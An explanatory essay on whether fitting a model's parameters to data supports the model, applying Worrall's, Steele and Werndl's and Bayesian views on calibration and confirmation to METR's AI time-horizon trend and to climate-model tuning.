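# Does fitting a model's parameters to data support the model? Calibration and confirmation in AI forecasting

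## Frameworks, free parameters and what a fit can support

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come from fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The forecaster usually picks the type of curve first, such as an exponential or a power law, and then uses data to set its numbers. Philosophers of science and statisticians disagree about what those data then support. Some hold that they support only the fitted curve, while others hold that they can also support, or count against, the choice of that type of curve. The disagreement matters to readers of AI forecasts because a close fit is often the main reason for believing one.

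A well-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the "time horizon" of a series of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes half the time. The tasks were mostly software and machine-learning problems, from about one second to 30 hours long. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They then extended the line to estimate when the horizon would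 reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029.

A horizon of 167 hours is about 91 times as long as 110 minutes, which is six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, so counting from o3's release gives the end of 2028. The published date is later because o3 is above the fitted line.

### Slope, shape and date

Those points on a chart might support three different claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

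The narrowest claim is that, if growth is exponential, horizons double about every seven months. Fitting a line estimates this rate, and the estimate has held up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons of individual systems changed much more. The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of period. METR (2026) repeated the measurements with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for systems released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The last two figures lie outside the original interval of 166 to 240 days, which covers random variation in tasks and test runs but not the choice of starting year.

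If the doubling time really has shortened, a single straight line is the wrong shape, which is a separate claim. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the measurements, METR defends the exponential because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap isn't decisive, because the sigmoid has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise the same error used in the comparison, whereas METR fitted logarithms. Ge and colleagues concede that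 data alone cannot rule out either shape. METR distrusts such curves because the left side of an S looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR also reports no sign of a slowdown in its later measurements, although it calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

Besides the slope and shape of the trend, the date depends on the trend continuing for years past the last data point and on 167 hours being the level that matters. Kwa and colleagues did not estimate that number from data. They chose it partly because of an earlier argument about what an AI with a one-month horizon could do, and partly because new employees begin to be useful after about a month. Their 80% interval for the date is about two years wide, but it leaves out what they say accounts for most of their uncertainty, namely changes in the trend and the difference between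 test tasks and real work. On the second point, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends similar lines to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, and describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, which is about as much as a fitted line can support by itself.

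### The basic terms

A *framework* is a general model with some values left open. In the METR example it is the statement that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with release date, give or take some scatter:

log₂(horizon) = a + t/D + error

Here t is the number of days since some starting date, a is the level of the line on that date, and D is the doubling time in days. The framework leaves a and D open, along with the width s of the bell curve if the errors follow one. These open values are the *free parameters*. An *instance* is the framework with all of them filled in, for example with a doubling time of 207 days, a specific starting level and a width of one doubling. Only an instance gives definite probabilities for what METR will measure, because the framework alone allows a doubling time of a week or a century.

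*Calibration* here means setting the free parameters by how well the instances fit the data. (Forecasters also use the word for a match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen.) Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, describe calibration with a toy framework much like METR's. The framework is a straight line whose slope and intercept can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with a fixed amount of scatter. This gives 16 instances, and calibrating the framework means comparing them with the data. Even a line far from the points is not strictly refuted, since a large error is always possible, but the points are very improbable given that line.

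The *likelihood* of an instance is the probability that the instance gives to the observed data. For a continuous quantity such as a time horizon, it is the height of the instance's probability curve at the observed value. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 from March 2023 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 had one of 56 minutes, a rise of 3.4 doublings in 713 days. Two instances can be compared on this rise if both start at GPT-4's value and allow a scatter of one doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration. An instance that doubles every 207 days predicts a rise of 3.4 doublings, which is almost exactly right, and has a likelihood of 0.40. An instance that doubles once a year predicts a rise of 2.0 doublings and has a likelihood of 0.15. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 2.7 in favour of the faster line.

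Evidence *confirms* a hypothesis when it increases the support for that hypothesis. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result confirms the 207-day instance relative to the one-year instance, and the ratio of 2.7 measures how strongly.

### How much support, and against what

A hypothesis can gain support and remain improbable. Suppose a forecaster considers only these two instances, and before seeing the result thinks yearly doubling is ten times as probable as doubling every 207 days. The result cuts those odds to about 3.7 to 1. The probability of the 207-day instance rises from 9% to 21%, but the forecaster should still think it unlikely. Steele and Werndl call this rise *incremental* confirmation, and use *absolute* confirmation to mean that confidence is now high enough. A forecaster who writes that the data "support" exponential growth could mean either.

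The effect of evidence on a hypothesis's probability also depends on which rivals are considered, so evidence can favour a hypothesis over one rival and still lower its probability overall. A third hypothesis might be a curve that passes exactly through the Claude 3.7 Sonnet value and allows a scatter of only 0.4 of a doubling. Its likelihood is about 1.0. If all three hypotheses started at one third, the probability of the 207-day instance falls to 26%, even though the evidence still favours it over the one-year instance by the same factor of 2.7.

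METR argues for exponential growth by comparing it with named rivals, linear and hyperbolic growth. The exponential fitted better than both, but that doesn't show it fits better than every alternative. To show that, a forecaster needs a likelihood for everything else, including the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed frameworks is right. Steele and Werndl point out that it is hard to say how probable the data would be if some unspecified hypothesis were true.

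### What AI forecasters fit and what they assume

*Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to training runs, that relate an AI system's loss (a measure of its prediction error) to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit the constants, such as the exponent of a power law, but they assume the power-law form and assume that it holds for training runs larger than any in the fit.

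With *time-horizon trends*, the fit determines the slope and level of the line, but its straightness is an assumption. Each point on the chart comes from an earlier fit, in which METR assumes a particular curve for how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced that curve with a more flexible one and got different horizons for some systems. They note, however, that estimating the horizons does not use release dates, so the assumed curve does not build in the growth over time.

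A *capability threshold* is the level on a measured scale at which a forecast puts a milestone, such as fully automated coding. Forecasters fit the trend leading to the threshold but mostly set the threshold by judgement. Some of the trend can rest on judgement too. According to a note by one of the METR time-horizon paper's main authors, one parameter in the AI Futures timelines model has little data behind it and can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

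### Two meanings of an "accepted" framework

In all these cases the forecaster accepts a framework and then fits it to data. Much of the dispute about fitting depends on which of two meanings "accepts" has.

A forecaster who fits a parameter to data may be treating the framework as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportion, and someone draws tickets at random, putting each one back. The framework is that every draw has the same chance of coming up black, and the one free parameter is that chance. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, the data strongly support a proportion of black tickets near 0.3. Confidence in the framework comes instead from knowing how the person made the draws.

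Or the forecaster may use the framework because it is simple and familiar, while doubting that it is true. Scientists often do this, and there is nothing wrong with it as long as the conclusion reflects the doubt.

Suppose a forecaster gives exponential growth a probability of 60% before looking at the data, and the data are three times as probable if growth is exponential as they are if it is not. (The probability of the data under a framework is an average over the framework's instances, which statisticians call its marginal likelihood.) The probability of exponential growth then rises to 82%. If the data had been three times *less* probable under exponential growth, it would have fallen to 33%. A forecaster who started at 100% would stay there in both cases. That forecaster could still use the data to choose between a doubling time of 207 days and one of 365, but the data could not add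 support for the framework, because its probability could not go any higher.

The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to set the parameters of an "already accepted" framework support the resulting instance but not the framework itself. On Steele and Werndl's reading, this rule follows from ordinary probability theory if "accepted" means certain. If it means adopted for convenience, the rule is a much stronger claim, and they reject it.

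METR's paper calculates its interval for the date of a one-month horizon by assuming that the trend is a straight line and varying the data and the fitting choices. It also tests that assumption by comparing the straight line with linear and hyperbolic growth, which the data might have favored instead. Both approaches are legitimate, but the width of the interval doesn't measure how sure anyone can be about the date, because it leaves out the possibility that the straight line is wrong.

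Climate scientists faced the same question years earlier. Aerosols, small airborne particles that come partly from industry, are believed to cool the climate overall, but the size of this effect, called the aerosol forcing, is very uncertain. Modellers therefore often tune it until their models match the temperature record. Many of them worried that the match then doesn't support the model. Steele and Werndl quote Randall and Wood's 2007 version of this worry, that once modellers have tuned a model to an observation, "the agreement with that observation cannot be used to build confidence in that model". If the modellers are already certain of everything in the model except the aerosol forcing, that is correct but not a cause for concern. If they are not certain, the agreement may well be evidence for the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how well rival models would match the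 same record after the same tuning.

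## Worrall's rule: the data support the fitted version, not the framework

Climate modellers who distrust a tuned match have a philosophical theory on their side. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) explains it with a case from optics in which nobody would object to the fitting. A physicist in the middle of the nineteenth century already accepts that light consists of waves. Her theory is a framework, because it doesn't specify the wavelength of any particular light, such as that of a sodium lamp. To find the wavelength, she shines the lamp through two narrow slits onto a screen, where the waves form bright and dark bands, and measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. The framework entails that

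λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits and D is the distance from the slits to the screen. If the slits are 0.1 millimetres apart, the screen is a metre away and X is 5.9 millimetres, the wavelength is 590 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

If light consists of waves, this measurement determines the wavelength to within a small experimental error, so it very strongly supports the version of the wave theory with that wavelength. But it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that light consists of waves, because the formula would have given a different wavelength for any other measured distance.

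Worrall therefore separates two kinds of support. Data give an instance of a framework *conditional* support if they single out that instance for anyone who already accepts the framework. They give it *unconditional* support if the instance entails the data and nobody needed the data to construct it. Only unconditional support spreads to the framework. Whether the data are older than the theory makes no difference, as Worrall also maintains in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014).

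### A theory that can absorb any fossil

A bad theory shows more clearly why the distinction is needed. Some creationists hold that God created the universe in 4004 BC, essentially as it is now. Fossils seem to be evidence against this view, but a creationist can reply, as the naturalist Philip Gosse did, that God made the rocks with patterns that look like the remains of extinct animals. In effect, the way God arranged the rocks is a free parameter, and each new fossil helps to set it. The resulting version of creationism entails the whole fossil record.

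The fossils give someone who is already sure that the world was created in 4004 BC an excellent reason to adopt this version of creationism, but they give no one a reason to become a creationist. Worrall points out that the logic is the same in the sodium case, and that the physicist is better off only because she had other evidence for the wave theory before she measured anything. In both cases, the fit justifies about as much confidence in the fitted version as one should already have in the framework, which may be none.

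### How a framework earns support of its own

Evidence can support a framework only through a specific version of it. This can happen when a version fitted to some data correctly predicts other data. With the wavelength set at 590 nanometres, the physicist can calculate the pattern the same lamp will make through a single slit. If that slit is 0.2 millimetres wide and the screen is again a metre away, the first dark band should be about 3 millimetres from the centre. The two-slit experiment did not guarantee this, so a match supports the wave theory as well as the wavelength.

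The discovery of Neptune had the same structure. Adams and Leverrier accepted Newton's theory and used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet had to be. The orbit of Uranus supported their model only if Newton was right, but finding Neptune supported Newton's theory itself.

Data can also support a framework directly if they follow from its central idea without any adjustment. Worrall's main example is retrogression, the apparent backward motion of the planets. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but sometimes it stops, moves westward for a while, and then turns east again. In Ptolemy's framework the planets circle a stationary Earth, and a planet on a single circle would never turn back. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore put Mars on a smaller circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round the large one, and chose the epicycle's size and speed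 to produce the observed retrogressions. In Copernicus's framework the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, and the Earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, so Mars seems to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it.

Copernicus didn't have to choose a parameter to get the planets' retrogressions, so they support his framework, even though astronomers had known about them for centuries. For Ptolemy, they support only the version with epicycles, and only if we already assume that the Earth stands still.

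The contrast holds for the existence of retrogressions but not for their exact timing and extent, which both theories had to fit by hand. Copernicus used plenty of epicycles too. The idea that planets circle the Sun also doesn't strictly entail retrogressions, because someone could add that Mars has an epicycle of its own, which turns only when the Earth is overtaking it and exactly cancels the effect. Worrall calls this assumption monstrous and says that Copernicus needed only natural ones. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, fairly complains that Worrall says very little about what makes an assumption natural. Most people will agree on what is natural for planets, but forecasters would find it much harder to agree on which growth curve is the natural one for AI.

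Ptolemy's epicycle puts Mars closest to the Earth, and therefore brightest, during a retrogression, and Mars is in fact brightest then. This was an independent success for Ptolemy's theory, although Worrall knows of no Ptolemaic astronomer who noticed it. It wouldn't have given anyone a reason to prefer Ptolemy's theory to Copernicus's, because Copernicus's has the same consequence without an epicycle.

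Worrall holds that correct predictions of this kind support a framework because such success would be a miracle if the framework were completely wrong. He admits that this intuition isn't much of a justification, and he concludes only that a successful framework is "along the right lines", not that it is true.

### Splitting the data

Critics of Worrall have produced many cases in which data plainly support a hypothesis that somebody built from them. Howson's urn is one. In another, the philosopher Deborah Mayo imagines averaging her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and getting 1121. It would be absurd to deny that the scores support this figure. Worrall agrees, but says the support depends on a condition that nobody notices because nobody doubts it. In Mayo's case the condition is the arithmetic that relates the scores to their average, and in Howson's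 it is that the proportion inside the urn stays fixed, which people who draw from urns normally take for granted. Worrall also denies that averaging the scores *tests* anything, because no result could have contradicted the average that came out.

This leaves cases in which the framework is in doubt and all the data went into the fit. In these cases, a defender of the rule can say that some of the data fixed the parameters and the rest tested the framework. Steele and Werndl (2016) note in *Model-Selection Theory* that defenders often stress the number of parameters, and they cite Worrall's *Error, tests and theory confirmation* (2010) as an example. If a framework has p free parameters, p data points are enough to set them, and only the remaining points can support the framework or count against it.

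Steele and Werndl give an example in which this works. Two frameworks say how a quantity z depends on x and y, with no error allowed:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Each framework has three free parameters. Suppose z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. Exactly one instance of each framework fits all three points. The first equation's instance has a = −2, b = 4 and c = 0. It predicts 10 at x = 3 and y = 4, while the other framework's instance predicts about 11.1. If the fourth measurement is 10, it refutes the framework with y². The three earlier measurements favoured neither framework. On Steele and Werndl's Bayesian analysis, the result also depends on the starting probabilities, which in this example give the three calibrating points the same likelihood under both frameworks.

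### Noisy data

The example works because the data strictly refute each wrong instance. That never happens once a framework includes an error term, as every framework in AI forecasting does in some form. Steele and Werndl conclude that calibration then never finishes. The fourth data point still carries information about the parameters, and so does the four-hundredth. A forecaster who holds them out for testing fits the parameters without that information.

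Three of METR's original measurements show how much this can matter. The exponential curve through GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes doubles every 211 days. For OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve predicts a horizon of about 66 minutes, but METR measured about 110. If the framework allowed no error, o3 would refute exponential growth. It would also refute linear growth, since a straight line through the same two measurements predicts only 60 minutes. But if the scatter around the curve is about one doubling, a miss of 0.7 of a doubling is unremarkable, and the sensible response is to revise the doubling time a little.

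If the forecaster instead fits the curve to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 and tests it on GPT-4, the doubling time is 52 days, and the curve predicts a horizon of about a quarter of a second for GPT-4. Both splits use the same method, but their slopes differ by a factor of four.

More data would make the disagreement smaller, but holding some of it back for testing would still make the estimate less precise. With twenty equally spaced points and the same scatter throughout, a slope estimated from the first ten has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) 2.8 times as large as a slope estimated from all twenty. A real test may be worth that loss of precision. But the forecaster has to decide how much of the data to use for fitting and how much for testing, whereas in the noise-free example the number of parameters determines the split.

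Worrall could reply that none of this counts against his account, because he limits it to deterministic theories, which entail their data outright. He also says he sees problems in existing attempts to cover probabilistic theories. But with that limit, a forecaster can't apply the account to data scattered around a trend without changing it.

### Frameworks that could have fitted anything

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes such a change. *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014), the opening essay of a journal issue on novel predictions, describes it as a restriction of Worrall's rule. The restricted rule applies only when a framework can be made to fit every possible outcome of an experiment, in which case no outcome of that experiment can confirm the framework.

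Schurz gives the reasoning in *Bayesianische Bestätigung des Irrationalen* ("Bayesian confirmation of the irrational"). Gosse's kind of creationism could have accommodated any rocks, so the rocks geologists found are no more probable if creationism is true than they were anyway. Such evidence doesn't change a hypothesis's probability. In symbols, if P(E|H) = P(E), then P(H|E) = P(H). If the fitted version then makes a new and correct prediction, that can raise the framework's probability as well.

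Schurz's restriction is safe only when the framework could have fitted the other outcomes equally well, taking into account how plausible the necessary parameter values were beforehand. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 25% if the framework is false, and the framework has one instance to match each outcome. If all four instances are equally plausible beforehand, the framework also gives each outcome 25%, so no result supports it. But if one instance was 70% plausible beforehand and its outcome occurs, the data are 2.8 times as probable under the framework as otherwise. They therefore support the framework, even though it could have accommodated every other outcome.

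A straight line through two points meets the condition, or comes close. Any two horizons, including those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie exactly on a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 6 minutes, the doubling time would have been 13 years, and if it had been 5 hours, 123 days. Unless the forecaster already had a view about doubling times, the two measurements do not support exponential growth.

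Twenty points, unlike two, can test whether a relationship is linear. Suppose that each measurement is free of error and can take one of ten values. Two measurements can come out in 100 ways, and in each case a straight line passes through both points. Twenty measurements can come out in 10²⁰ ways, but at most 100 of these lie on a straight line, because the first two values determine the other eighteen. If all twenty points do lie on a line, the hypothesis that the relationship is linear has passed a test it could very easily have failed.

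A forecaster would normally fit the line to all twenty points at once. Under the blunt rule against double-counting, which Mayo (2014) states in order to criticise it, none of the points could then support anything, and this is clearly wrong. Schurz's restriction avoids this result, and so does splitting the data, since two points fix the line and the other eighteen test it.

If a straight-line framework leaves the width of the scatter open, some version of it can accommodate any twenty points, but the framework won't fit every set equally well. If the points are scattered ten times as widely around the line, the highest likelihood that any version reaches is ten times lower for each point, and so 10²⁰ times lower for all twenty. A close fit is therefore evidence for a straight line over frameworks that fit the points badly, but it isn't evidence against an S-curve that is nearly straight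 over the same range.

### Does it matter which data do the fitting?

Votsis's more basic objection applies even without noise. Suppose two sets of data are equally accurate and varied, and either set alone would fix a framework's parameters at the same values. A scientist who fits the framework to set A and then predicts set B must say that only B supports the framework. If she had begun with B, she would have to say that only A does. The framework, the instance and the data are the same both times, and only the order of work has changed. Yet Worrall insists that the same theory and the same evidence should always give the same confirmation.

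Worrall had considered almost exactly this case. He argues that the framework gets one unit of support either way, because it needs one piece of data to set a parameter and then gets the other right. A rival that had to be fitted to both would get none, and a theory that entailed both without any fitting would get two. Votsis thinks this ignores the problem, because the rule still gives conflicting results for A and for B.

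For a forecaster, the answer is better than Votsis allows. Someone choosing between exponential growth and an S-curve wants to know how much the whole set of measurements favours one over the other, not which measurements provide the support. But the answer commits Worrall to treating support as a property of the whole data set. He can no longer say that a particular measurement supports the instance and not the framework, which is how he states the rule. Counting units also requires that both orders of work lead to the same instance. They do for sodium light, but with the METR measurements they led to doubling times of 211 and 52 days.

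Votsis also agrees with Mayo about the SAT scores. If someone had guessed an average of 1121 beforehand, we would check the guess by averaging the scores, and they would support it completely. He sees no reason why the scores should support the number any less when it was calculated from them. Worrall can concede this without giving up much, since the example contains no framework that anyone doubts.

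Votsis and Worrall agree that the fossils don't support the creationist framework, but they differ about whether the history of the fitting explains why. Votsis holds that the fossils confirm Gosse's version, because they are part of what it asserts. However, he adds that support for one part of a hypothesis doesn't spread to another part if the two are probabilistically unrelated, so the fossils don't support the claim about God.

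### When nobody has accepted the framework yet

Under Worrall's rule, a forecaster who already accepts a framework can carry their confidence in it over to the fitted version. If exponential growth has a probability of 60%, a particular exponential trend can't have a higher one, however closely it fits the data points.

What to do is much less clear when the framework itself is in question. Steele and Werndl describe a 2007 study in which Willett and colleagues compared two frameworks for explaining the rise in humidity near the Earth's surface between 1973 and 2003. One included human and natural influences, and the other only natural ones. Each framework had a free parameter for how strongly humidity responds to each influence, so the first had two and the second had one. Willett and colleagues set these parameters from the humidity record. Both responses in the first framework were clearly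 different from zero, and the researchers concluded that no setting of the natural-only framework fit the record satisfactorily. They preferred the framework with human influences on the basis of the same record they had used to set the parameters.

Read literally, Worrall's rule forbids that last step. Yet the failure of every natural-only instance is surely a reason to doubt the natural-only framework, and the record could have come out differently. Splitting the data or adopting Schurz's restriction would allow the comparison. Neither would settle how far the comparison should move someone who began undecided, or how much the extra parameter should count against the framework that has it. The usual way to answer such questions is to assign probabilities to the frameworks and update them. Worrall distrusts this method because it lets people start from almost any probabilities, but he offers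 no other way to quantify the support.

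## Calculating what a fit does to the framework with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, quantifies this support. For two frameworks, F and G, the odds of F against G after seeing evidence E equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio P(E|F)/P(E|G).

For a framework, this probability is an average over its instances:

P(E|F) = Σᵢ P(E|Fᵢ) × P(Fᵢ|F)

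The Fᵢ are the instances of F. P(E|Fᵢ) is the likelihood of one instance, and P(Fᵢ|F) is how plausible that instance was before the data, assuming F is true. The sum is the *framework likelihood*.

Suppose exponential growth had only the two instances compared earlier, doubling every 207 days and doubling once a year, with likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.15. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the framework's likelihood would be about 0.27. If yearly doubling were ten times as plausible beforehand, the framework's likelihood would be only about 0.17, even though the best-fitting line would be the same.

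Each instance's likelihood enters this sum once. The same likelihoods also determine which instance is now the most probable, so a single calculation both calibrates the framework and compares it with its rivals. Steele and Werndl point out that "double-counting" is a misleading name for this practice, because it uses the evidence only once. A forecaster would count the evidence twice if they multiplied the odds by the same ratio again.

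### Better fits and more plausible fits

A framework can gain on a rival either because its instances fit the data better on average or because the instances that fit were more plausible beforehand.

Steele and Werndl illustrate the first way with the straight-line framework described earlier, whose slope and intercept can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. They compare it with a curve, y = αt² + β, where α and β can each take the same four values. Each framework has 16 instances, and all of them start out equally plausible.

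Suppose that y is 3, 5 and 7 at t = 1, 2 and 3, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 1. The line y = 2t + 1 passes through all three points. The best-fitting curve, y = t² + 1, predicts 2, 5 and 10, which makes the data about 150 times less probable than the line does. Averaged over each framework's instances, the data are about 250 times as probable under the straight-line framework as under the curved one. This ratio is larger than the one between the best fits because several other lines also pass close to the points, while hardly any of the other curves do. Within the straight-line framework, the same three points raise the probability of y = 2t + 1 from 1 in 16 to 57%.

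Climate scientists reason like this too, though they don't always describe it in these terms. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann used the temperature record of the past two and a half centuries to narrow down the aerosol forcing and the climate sensitivity, which is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. They also compared a framework that included both human and natural influences on the climate with one that included only human influences. On physical grounds, they allowed the aerosol forcing to lie anywhere between 0 and −3 watts per square metre, and the sensitivity anywhere between 1 and 5°C.

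As Steele and Werndl recount, Harvey and Kaufmann first found the instance from either framework that best matched the record. They then used a statistical test to identify which other instances were not significantly worse. Every instance that survived came from the framework with natural influences and had an aerosol forcing between 0 and −1.5. The same record had both halved the range for the aerosol forcing and counted against the framework without natural influences.

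Harvey and Kaufmann did not calculate framework likelihoods, and Steele and Werndl complain that their assumptions about model error are unclear. In reconstructing the argument, Steele and Werndl suppose that the record might be nine times as probable under the surviving instances as under the rest. Even then, the strength of the support depends on how much of the winning framework's prior probability the survivors had. If they had half, the record favours the framework by 5 to 1. If they had a tenth, the ratio is only 1.8 to 1. If every aerosol value was equally plausible at the start, the survivors could have had at most half, because they occupy only half of the original range.

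The second way works even when the models fit equally well. Steele and Werndl's example is a pair of climate models that Knutti and colleagues published in 2002 and 2003. Only the later model represents the carbon cycle explicitly. Knutti and colleagues assumed beforehand that the indirect aerosol forcing, which works mainly through clouds, was probably near −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Both models matched past temperatures with a forcing of roughly −1.5 to 0.2, so the data favoured neither.

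If the 2002 model had instead needed a forcing between about −2.7 and −1, the data would have slightly favoured the 2003 model, because the values it needed were more probable. The bell curve for the forcing has about 58% of its area in the range the 2003 model needed and 46% in the range the 2002 model would have needed, a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1.

### Constant growth and varying growth

Steele and Werndl deliberately chose a line and a curve with the same number of free parameters. But frameworks often differ in flexibility, and a small example shows how that difference affects the calculation.

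Suppose a measure of progress can double only once, twice or three times a year. Under framework C, the rate is constant. Under framework V, it is drawn independently each year, with equal chances of 1, 2 and 3. Under framework S, it is constant for two years and then rises. The starting rate under C and S is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3.

If measurements contain no error and the first year's reading is 2, the reading has a probability of 1/3 under C, because one of C's three instances predicted it. Its probability under V is also 1/3. The reading therefore fixes C's free parameter without changing the odds between C and V, which is consistent with Worrall's rule. If the second reading is also 2, its probability is 1 under C, whose rate is now fixed, and still 1/3 under V, so the odds in favour of C triple.

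The first reading was neutral only because it was equally probable under C and V. If the prior probability of a rate of 2 under C had been 60%, the same reading would have favoured C by 1.8 to 1.

To add noise, go back to equal chances for the three rates, and let each reading be right with probability 0.8 and take each of the two wrong values with probability 0.1. For readings of 2 and 2, the likelihoods of C's instances are:

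- Rate 1: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Rate 2: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Rate 3: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Their average is 0.22. S has the same likelihood, because it is identical to C in the first two years. Under V every reading has a probability of 1/3, so any pair has a probability of 1/9, or 0.111. If the three frameworks start out equally probable, C and S rise to about 40% each and V falls to about 20%.

Now suppose the readings are 1 and 3. A constant rate of 1 gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a rate of 3 also gives 0.08, and a rate of 2 gives 0.01. The average for C is about 0.057, roughly half of V's 0.111.

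| Readings | Likelihood of C | Likelihood of S | Likelihood of V | Probabilities afterwards (C, S, V) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.111 | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.111 | 25%, 25%, 50% |

C can still be fitted to the second pair of readings, with rates of 1 and 3 tied for the best fit. A forecaster who reported only a best-fitting constant rate would have calibrated C correctly, but readers of the forecast could not tell that the same data had made constant growth less likely.

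This calculation also avoids the puzzle that Votsis raised about which data do the fitting and which do the testing. If we take the readings one at a time, the first reading of 2 has a probability of 1/3 under C, and after it the probability that the rate is 2 is 0.8. The second reading of 2 then has a probability of 0.66 (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for each of the other rates). Multiplying 1/3 by 0.66 gives 0.22 again. The answer is the same if we start with the second year or use both readings at once.

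Philosophers have long argued over a historical version of this puzzle. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, used measurements of some of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum to devise a formula for their wavelengths, and it also gave other lines that he hadn't known about. The philosopher Carl Hempel asked whether those other lines would have confirmed the formula just as strongly if Balmer had known about them from the start. Howson (1989), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses "predictionism" for the view that they could not have confirmed it as strongly. He rejects this view, arguing that support depends on the hypothesis's prior probability and not on whether someone proposed it before or after the evidence.

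Howson's answer needs a prior probability that doesn't already reflect the evidence. The example stipulates one for C and V, but such a prior is much harder to assign when a forecaster picked the framework after looking at the chart.

### Why certainty leaves nothing to gain

A forecaster who starts at 100% stays there because of the form Bayes' theorem takes for a framework and everything that competes with it:

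P(F|E) = P(E|F) P(F) / [P(E|F) P(F) + P(E|not F) P(not F)]

If P(F) is 1, then P(not F) is 0 and the second term in the brackets disappears. The top and bottom of the fraction are now the same, so P(F|E) is 1 too. This holds for any evidence that F doesn't rule out completely, however well or badly F fits it.

A forecaster who is certain that growth is constant and sees noisy readings of 1 and 3 will therefore assign a probability of 47% to a rate of 1, 6% to a rate of 2 and 47% to a rate of 3. The mismatch between the two years made C half as probable as V in the table, but it only makes this forecaster less sure what the constant rate is.

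Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If C starts at 99% and V at 1%, readings of 2 and 2 raise C to 99.5%, and readings of 1 and 3 lower it to about 98%. The likelihood ratios are the same as for someone undecided, but they change the probabilities very little.

Climate scientists also calibrate within a single framework. *Origins of a Relatively Tight Lower Bound* (Albright et al., 2021) estimated the aerosol forcing and the climate sensitivity together from surface temperatures between 1850 and 2019. The estimated forcing was −0.85 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of −1.3 to −0.50, and the estimated sensitivity was 3.4°C, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 6.1°C. Like METR's interval for the date of a one-month horizon, these ranges don't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

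### Frameworks that agree about the past

The readings of 2 and 2 raised the combined probability of C and S from 67% to 80% and lowered the probability of V. They did not change the odds between C and S, because both frameworks give the same probability to any given pair of readings. The ratio of their likelihoods is therefore 1, whatever the readings in the first two years. A forecaster who thought C nine times as plausible as S beforehand should still think so afterwards.

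They predict different rates for the third year. Suppose the speed-up in S adds one doubling a year. If all three frameworks started with equal probability, then after readings of 2 in each of the first two years, the third year's rate has a probability of about 46% of being 2 and about 46% of being 3. Most of the remainder goes to a rate of 1. A forecaster who had considered only C would have given a rate of 2 a probability of 97%. The two forecasts use the same data and the same fitted rate for the first two years, and they differ only because one includes S.

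Holding out one of the first two years as a test wouldn't help, because C and S predict it equally well. Only the third year's reading can distinguish them, and a 2 would favour C by about 7 to 1. Until then, any preference for C has to come from something besides the fit, such as C's simplicity or an understanding of what is causing the growth.

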